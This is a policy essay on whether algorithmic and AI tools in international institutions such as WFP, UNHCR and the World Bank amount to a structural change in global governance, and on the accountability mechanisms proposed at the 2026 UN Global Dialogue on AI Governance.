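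Many international institutions didn't meet the argument's first premise to begin with. The people affected by their decisions had no right to contest them, so an algorithm could not take that right away. The Malawian farmers whose government bought drought insurance had never heard of the policy. The cholera victims in Haiti could not get a hearing from the UN, in a case that involved no computer.

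Algorithmic decision-making can still make things worse, and the type of algorithm matters a great deal. A finance ministry can recalculate its IDA allocation, but it could not do the same with a deal that diplomats struck in private. A rejected applicant in Togo could hardly check how a model had used her phone calls. Danaher's argument is therefore a good objection to the phone model but a weak one to the IDA formula.

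### What Weber would have recognised

People who see continuity can point out that the theory of rule by impersonal procedure is decades older than machine learning. The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, described bureaucracy as government by written rules, files and trained officials who treat cases alike whoever is involved. He also discussed an image of the modern judge as a slot machine that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict at the bottom.

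Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore applied Weber's ideas to international organisations in *Rules for the World* (2004). They argued that these organisations have power of their own because they sort the world into categories and others defer to their expertise and apparent neutrality. One of their cases is the return of Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh to Burma in the 1990s. They argued that as UNHCR came to prefer sending refugees home, its staff loosened their definition of a voluntary return.

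The Rohingya fled to Bangladesh again in 2017. This time UNHCR registered them with biometrics as "Myanmar nationals", a label that many of them saw as erasing who they were. Fast recounts, from Madianou's book, that there were protests and that the refugees' data later reached the authorities they had fled. In both decades an agency's category had serious consequences for people with little say over it. Biometrics made this old power over categories more dangerous to the people it was meant to help, because the records spread beyond the agency and a person can't change her iris the way she could change a name or an address.

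The argument for continuity is that international organisations have long governed through procedures and categories, and that algorithms extend this form of rule by adding more of them. This argument works well for points tables and funding formulas. It works less well for learned models, because Weber's slot machine produced reasons along with its verdict, and learned models usually do not.

### A ranking that changed national laws

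International institutions also used numbers to shift power well before the current wave of AI. Kevin Davis, Benedict Kingsbury and Sally Engle Merry studied indicators, scores and rankings that compare countries, as a way of governing. A ranking simplifies a complicated question and encourages governments to compete, so whoever designs it can influence policy without passing a law.

The World Bank's Doing Business project scored business regulation and property rights in 190 economies. Johns discusses research by Liam McHugh-Russell and Sam Schueth on the project's effects. In Georgia, the project helped to reshape company and property law, customs, tax administration and labour law. According to McHugh-Russell, it drew much of its authority from statistics linking its scores to economic benefits, and it relied on flawed methods to treat those links as causal.

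A Georgian worker whose protections changed had no vote on the Bank's scoring. The use of such indicators seems to be an important change in who influences national law, and it didn't require AI. This counts against the idea that AI started the trend.

The legal scholar Michael Riegner expects institutions to rely less on ranking whole states and more on detailed data. Gordon treats this as a further step in the same development. If Riegner is right, scores will more often apply to households rather than states, and households usually have nobody to dispute a score for them the way a finance ministry's economists can dispute a country's.

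### Is the algorithm the right place to start?

Johns doubts that algorithmic decision-making is a structural change in global governance. In a published conversation (Du and Johns 2026, *Encounters in International Law*), she explains that she began with the algorithms in scientific and financial models while studying conflicts over dams on the Mekong River. Disputes that might have gone to court elsewhere had become disputes about how to model fish and sediment. Over time she became less sure that the algorithm was the best place to start, and more interested in where the data come from, where they go and who is entitled to them.

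Several of the failures in aid and health systems support her argument. Malawi's drought model assumed the wrong type of maize. Some of the sources on Germany's outbreak board had stopped supplying data without anyone noticing. Once the company had merged Mariam's record with another woman's, almost any algorithm would have stopped her payments.

But decisions depend on more than data. When IDA lowered the exponent in its formula, it shifted weight towards lower-rated countries even where no rating had changed. Anyone who followed only the data would have missed that. It seems better to start with a decision that matters to someone and work backwards to whatever determined it, which might be the data, the formula or a budget cut.

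In her discussion with Du, Johns also explains that she speaks of the "provocations" of the digital to avoid assuming either that technology must deepen inequality or that it must set people free. But she thinks one can treat the turn to digital technology as a profound structural challenge to the international legal order. She doubts that algorithms are the right place to look for a major change, though she still expects to find one.

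### Three tests

Nearly any example shows some change and some continuity, so the two sides can argue without addressing each other's claims. It would help if they agreed on which observations could count against either position.

| Test | If the change is structural | If it is mostly continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the criteria? | The people formally in charge can't change them in practice, because the power has passed to suppliers or modellers, or the system revises itself | The same boards, ministries and headquarters change them by familiar procedures |
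| Can people still demand reasons? | Officials can no longer explain individual results, even to someone entitled to an explanation | Explanations are about as good or bad as before |
| Does the change survive removal of the tool? | Authority stays with its new holders, or the institution can't go back | Officials take up the decision again much as they used to |

So far, the evidence on who can change the criteria mostly points to continuity rather than structural change. States set the exponent in IDA's allocation formula, and the agencies in Kenya's refugee camps rewrote the ration rules themselves. In Lebanon, field staff lost the power to alter individual results to researchers and UN officials. That power moved within the institutions and their close partners, much as it did when computers came to the Dutch student grants office decades ago.

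A better version of the test would follow one criterion over time, before and after an agency adopts a model, and record who proposed each change to the criterion, who approved it, and whether the approvers understood it. If a board used to debate the criteria and now approves each new version of a model without being able to question it, authority has moved away from the board even though the minutes look the same.

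The case for structural change is stronger on whether people can demand reasons, but only for some tools. Published formulas can make reasons easier to get, while learned models, such as those behind WFP's hunger estimates or Togo's phone model, can make them harder to get. The law also makes a difference, since EU data protection law entitles people to more of an explanation than the UN Secretariat's rules do. An institution that offers no explanation may be unable to give one, or may have no duty to.

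An agency could measure this by taking 200 families it has turned down, half under the old method and half under the new, and asking staff to explain each refusal. It would then count the explanations that are specific enough for the family to spot a mistake. "Your score was too high" would not count, but "We recorded that your husband has a job" would, and hearing it would have saved Mariam five months.

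If a change is structural, it should survive the removal of the tool that produced it. The World Bank's pandemic facility closed in 2021, and when Ebola came back in 2026 the Bank's help included an ordinary grant, which looks like continuity with earlier practice. The Bank also discontinued its Doing Business ranking in 2021, over irregularities in the data, and launched a successor, Business Ready, in 2024. The laws that governments had changed to improve their scores did not lapse when the ranking ended, which is what we would expect if the change were structural.

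Palantir's software at WFP is harder to classify because nobody has tried removing it. Auditors reportedly found no clearly defined exit strategy, which suggests that leaving would be difficult. But difficulty leaving isn't enough to prove a change in authority, since an agency would also struggle without its trucks. A tool passes this test only if removing it shows that someone other than the agency had been making the agency's choices, or that the agency's own staff could no longer make them.

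Aid cuts may soon provide more evidence. Fast points out that the American aid agency USAID paid for much of the data infrastructure behind humanitarian work until the US government closed the agency in 2025, and that it is unclear who will pay now. Some agencies will probably lose forecasts, surveys or registries they depend on. If their field offices go back to visiting families and making reasonable choices, the tools changed less than Gordon and Johns think. But if the people who knew how to do that have left, the officers will regain their old authority without knowing how to use it.

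## What new arrangements could follow?

International institutions could keep their present structure but use fewer people and more software. Some possible changes would also shift authority. Member states might settle more decisions in advance and leave less to secretariats. Governments might use AI to get better terms in treaty talks. New bodies might audit the AI tools and hear complaints.

### What AI agents bring within reach

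An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, instead of answering one question at a time. In late 2026, agents can work on a computer task for hours with little help, searching files, writing and running code, and revising their own drafts. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaigners point out that some assistants work across several applications and devices.

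Verfassungsblog (2025) lists tasks that an international human rights court could automate while its judges keep their discretion. Software could summarise long complaints, translate key texts, group complaints about similar violations by the same state, guide new staff to precedents and predict outcomes. An agent could do similar work for a secretariat. Overnight, it could sort 150 governments' comments on a draft, find clauses that conflict with an earlier resolution and suggest new wording, though it couldn't commit a government to that wording.

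Mistakes in this work are easy to miss. ICAAD, a human rights group, reports that a UN scientific panel of 40 experts warned that AI can give plausible but wrong answers and that people tend to trust machines too much.

### Fixed criteria and a smaller secretariat

Member states could agree on a formula or trigger, have software apply it, and keep a small secretariat to maintain it. Some signs point in this direction. The UN has cut about a fifth of its staff, and the number of active anticipatory action plans rose by 70 percent in a year, though neither seems to have caused the other. McGregor (2018) warned in *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that organisations facing budget cuts might shrink parts of their mandate while expanding their technology.

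This arrangement would be fairly easy to adopt because an organisation's governing body could approve it through ordinary votes on policy and budgets. States that pay for the secretariat would save money, and all members would know the criteria beforehand.

The main objection is that a formula needs people to supply its inputs and notice when it is wrong. IDA's formula needs staff to make 1,248 judgements (16 ratings for each of 78 countries). In Malawi, people discovered through household surveys and fieldwork that the drought model assumed the wrong variety of maize. An agent could have tested the model against many past seasons, but only fieldwork would have shown what farmers were now planting. If a secretariat becomes too small to do such work, its donors save money while the people whom the formula misses go without help.

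### AI in treaty negotiations

A government can use AI to prepare for negotiations without anyone's consent. Deeks imagines the United States negotiating an extradition treaty with Russia in *High-Tech International Law* (2020). In this scenario, American lawyers and data scientists compare Russia's 50 existing extradition treaties to find its usual terms and its rare concessions. They search Russian social media for signs of which provisions will be controversial. During a break, they run emotion recognition software on secretly recorded video of the Russian team to look for deception.

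Government lawyers did none of this when Deeks was writing. She expected the effect on the balance of power to depend largely on who could get each tool.

| Availability | Example | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Free or cheap | Translation and interpretation | Delegations whose lawyers aren't fluent in one of the UN's six official languages |
| Public code that is costly to adapt | Predicting the likely outcome of a negotiation | States with data scientists and good data |
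| Secret | Covert emotion recognition | A few states with strong intelligence services |

General-purpose models have probably made some of the work in the middle row much less laborious since 2020. A mission of three diplomats can now have a model compare 50 published treaties in an afternoon. The model can't give them the other side's confidential instructions, so states with good intelligence services keep that advantage. Deeks doubts that secret AI tools differ in kind from the intelligence advantages some states already have.

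Even a tool that everyone can use may favour existing arrangements, because it learns from past agreements. If island states wanted compensation for land lost to the sea, a model that found few precedents could rate the demand as hopeless. Deeks warns that negotiators might then drop a provision they had thought achievable.

She sees four possible results:

- States reach agreement faster and on more issues.
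- They reach agreement more easily, but on terms that favour the states with better tools.
- States without the tools refuse to negotiate or to ratify the result.
- Little changes, because the tools don't work well or everyone has them.

Cheap models make the last result more likely for work on published documents. If a state gains an edge through secret tools, other states may become less willing to deal with it, or refuse to. Deeks cites Timor-Leste, which took Australia to arbitration and to the International Court of Justice after Australia reportedly bugged its cabinet office during talks on a maritime treaty.

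A secretariat could narrow the gap by giving every delegation the same treaty comparisons. Members would have to approve the budget, and states with better tools would have little reason to support it. Small missions would also depend on the secretariat's choice of which treaties to include.

### A body that audits tools and hears complaints

An independent inspector could examine an agency's models and records, test them for errors and suspend a tool that fails. The European Data Protection Supervisor is a partial precedent for this role. A separate panel could hear people whose appeals the agency has rejected. The UN Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida sanctions list and the data protection commission of the International Committee of the Red Cross are partial precedents for the panel.

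At an agency such as WFP, the Board would have to create both bodies, fund them and require the Executive Director to follow their decisions. The panel could be expensive. If a reviewer needed one hour per case and worked 1,700 hours a year, the 12,000 complaints about the new ration categories in Kenya would keep seven reviewers busy for a year, and the roughly 75,000 appeals in Lebanon in 2021 would need 44. A panel that heard only rejected appeals would need fewer reviewers. The agency would also have to set aside money for the families who won.

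Such a panel could order the agency to separate Mariam's record from the other woman's. It would have much weaker grounds to order the agency to stop ranking families, because ranking them was a policy choice.

### Should scrutiny start with the tool or with the choice to use it?

Benvenisti (2018), in *Upholding democracy amid the challenges of new technology*, argues that the law of global governance should protect human dignity and the democratic state as well as hold institutions to account. After the Second World War, lawyers trusted international organisations and shielded them from review. From the mid-1990s, scholars sought to make these organisations accountable by borrowing ideas from domestic public law, which requires an authority to communicate with the people it affects. Benvenisti thinks a "culture of accountability" may have taken root, but that its tools are poorly suited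 to machine decisions, because a machine works from raw data rather than an exchange with people.

McGregor's article replies to Benvenisti's. As McGregor explains, Benvenisti objects that algorithms sort people into groups, whereas the law should treat each person as unique, and that algorithms distort officials' duty to exercise discretion with an open mind. The first objection also applies to rules on paper. A rule that gives food to families with three children under five sorts people into groups too, and a mother may prefer that rule to relying on an official's opinion of her.

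McGregor accepts that tools need scrutiny but thinks the scrutiny usually starts too late. When a public body gives up an established way of working, we normally expect it to justify the change publicly. But when the change comes from adopting new technology, people tend to treat it as an upgrade and discuss how to make the algorithm fairer or keep a human in the loop. By then the body has changed the role of discretion without anyone asking whether it should.

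One of McGregor's examples, taken from Johns, is the UN refugee agency. Two guides from the 1990s described deciding refugee claims as intensely human work, with a small role for computers. Biometric registration later changed that work profoundly. McGregor wants institutions to justify such changes before making them, and to let the people affected take part.

In Mariam's case, someone scrutinizing the tool would ask how the company matches names. McGregor would first ask why the agency wanted a ranking, and whether its officers would stop visiting families. Only McGregor's questions would give anyone a chance to defend the visits.

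An institution often knows least about a tool when it adopts it. The mistake in Malawi's drought model came to light only after a harvest failed. An institution may also never make a single decision to adopt a tool. WFP's partnership with Palantir, for example, grew out of a pilot. Institutions that review a tool before adoption therefore need to review it again after it has produced some results, and the reviewers need the power to end a pilot.

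### Who should have a say?

Erman and Furendal (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that people often use "AI governance" to mean whatever produces good outcomes, when it also needs political legitimacy, which depends partly on procedure. In an earlier essay, *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction* (2023), they distinguish governance *of* AI, such as a law on chatbots, from governance *by* AI, such as a model that helps to allocate aid. A model can work well and comply with every law on AI, yet still contribute to decisions that the people affected never authorised.

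The chapter *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026) asks what should be under control, who should have a say, and how legitimate governance should come about. The second question is particularly awkward for an aid agency. Refugees in Kakuma had the most at stake in the new ration categories, but donors supplied the money and Kenya's government led the rollout. Giving refugees a vote on the criteria would make the process more legitimate to them, but donors might give less in response.

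In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept that technology companies may strengthen transparency and accountability, but argue that they lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic. For example, Palantir could publish everything its software does at WFP without giving anyone in a refugee camp a say over it.

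Furendal, in *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, adds a conflict between global and local needs. A few multinational companies build AI systems for a world market, but public bodies use them in places where laws, data and people's circumstances differ. A system that doesn't fit local conditions can make worse decisions and waste money instead of saving it. International agencies can also create this problem when they "build once, use many", as WFP's data chief puts it.

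Furendal would let rule-based software handle routine, low-stakes decisions if it is transparent and someone is accountable for it. He thinks decisions that involve value judgements or major effects on society need more public deliberation, and that an institution can't hand them over entirely to machine learning without losing democratic legitimacy. Aid lists are hard to classify this way because processing 4,000 household records is routine for the agency, but the stakes are high for the widow at number 1,640 if she is left out. It would make sense to classify such a decision by what the person could lose rather than by how routine the processing is.

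### The proposals made in Geneva

In early July 2026, 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting ended without a negotiated outcome. ICAAD reports that co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said the world had enough AI principles but lacked practical mechanisms to carry them out. Participants proposed several such mechanisms, mostly for governments and companies rather than for the UN's own tools.

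| Proposal | Who would have to agree for an aid agency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A right to contest and correct decisions | Its governing body | Reviewers, and a reserve for people who win |
| A named person who can stop the system | Its management | Enough time to examine cases |
| A permanent record of harms | Donors, and states where UN bodies need stronger mandates | Long-term funding for the groups that collect evidence |
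| Certification of AI products | A standards body, then the agency's purchasing office | Testing, and perhaps fewer suppliers |

**A right to remedy.** In *Human Rights and AI Governance*, Lampell (2026) of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law called for people to be able to contest and correct harmful decisions made with AI's help, and for a clearly accountable actor to remain in the process. The Global Network Initiative report adds that the law should set reasonable time limits. A 30-day limit, for example, would have spared Mariam four of the five months she went without money. This proposal would help her most, and WFP's Board could adopt something similar without a treaty or any change to the UN's immunity.

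In the United Nations' session transcript *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, says real oversight requires an identified person with authority, competence, time, independence, and the power to alter or stop the system. This is far more demanding than the UN Secretariat's present rule, which doesn't define a review. But an agency could easily name the person without meeting the other requirements, and that person would then be the obvious one to blame.

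Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, propose a permanent international mechanism to document harm from AI. They argue that scientific assessments take time and that the people affected often notice a problem first. Their plan would fund local groups and journalists, set common standards for evidence, and send the results to existing UN human rights bodies instead of building a new institution.

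With such a record, someone might notice that 800 families with common names had all lost their aid in the same week. But much of the UN's human rights system reviews states, so complaints about a UN agency would need a separate procedure.

ICAAD points to Australia's Robodebt scheme as evidence that outsiders catch errors that governments miss. The scheme spread people's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with their fortnightly benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she properly claimed benefits. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. In-house lawyers had warned of the problem in 2014, before the launch, but the scheme ended only in 2019, after a legal aid body took the government to court.

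ICAAD uses the case to argue for funding groups like itself, though the facts support that argument well. The case also shows the limits of documentation, because someone with equally good evidence against WFP would not have a court to go to, as the legal aid body did.

**Certification.** Lampell also suggests certifying AI products, much as green building schemes certify offices, with independent oversight and checks on discrimination, transparency and misuse. Governments would tie their purchases to certification, and UN agencies could do the same, giving suppliers a commercial reason to comply. Certification would be less useful for catching errors that depend on local conditions. A drought model could pass every test and still give wrong results in a district because it was built for a type of maize that farmers there don't grow.

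### Would states agree?

UN member states are divided on proposals based on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the Dialogue statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The chairs nevertheless listed human rights among four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A state can accept a mention of human rights in a non-binding summary and still oppose a body that could rule against it.

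*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) points out that including every state makes the forum legitimate but also makes agreement harder. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

EJIL: Talk! describes a more hopeful theme that recurred in Geneva, universal access to AI together with the capacity to govern it. This could lead to a bargain in which richer states pay for computing and training, and poorer states accept stronger rights of complaint. Even without such a bargain, the 36 states on WFP's Board could give people on WFP's lists a right to a remedy. WFP's donors would have to pay for the reviewers when they are already cutting their funding for food.
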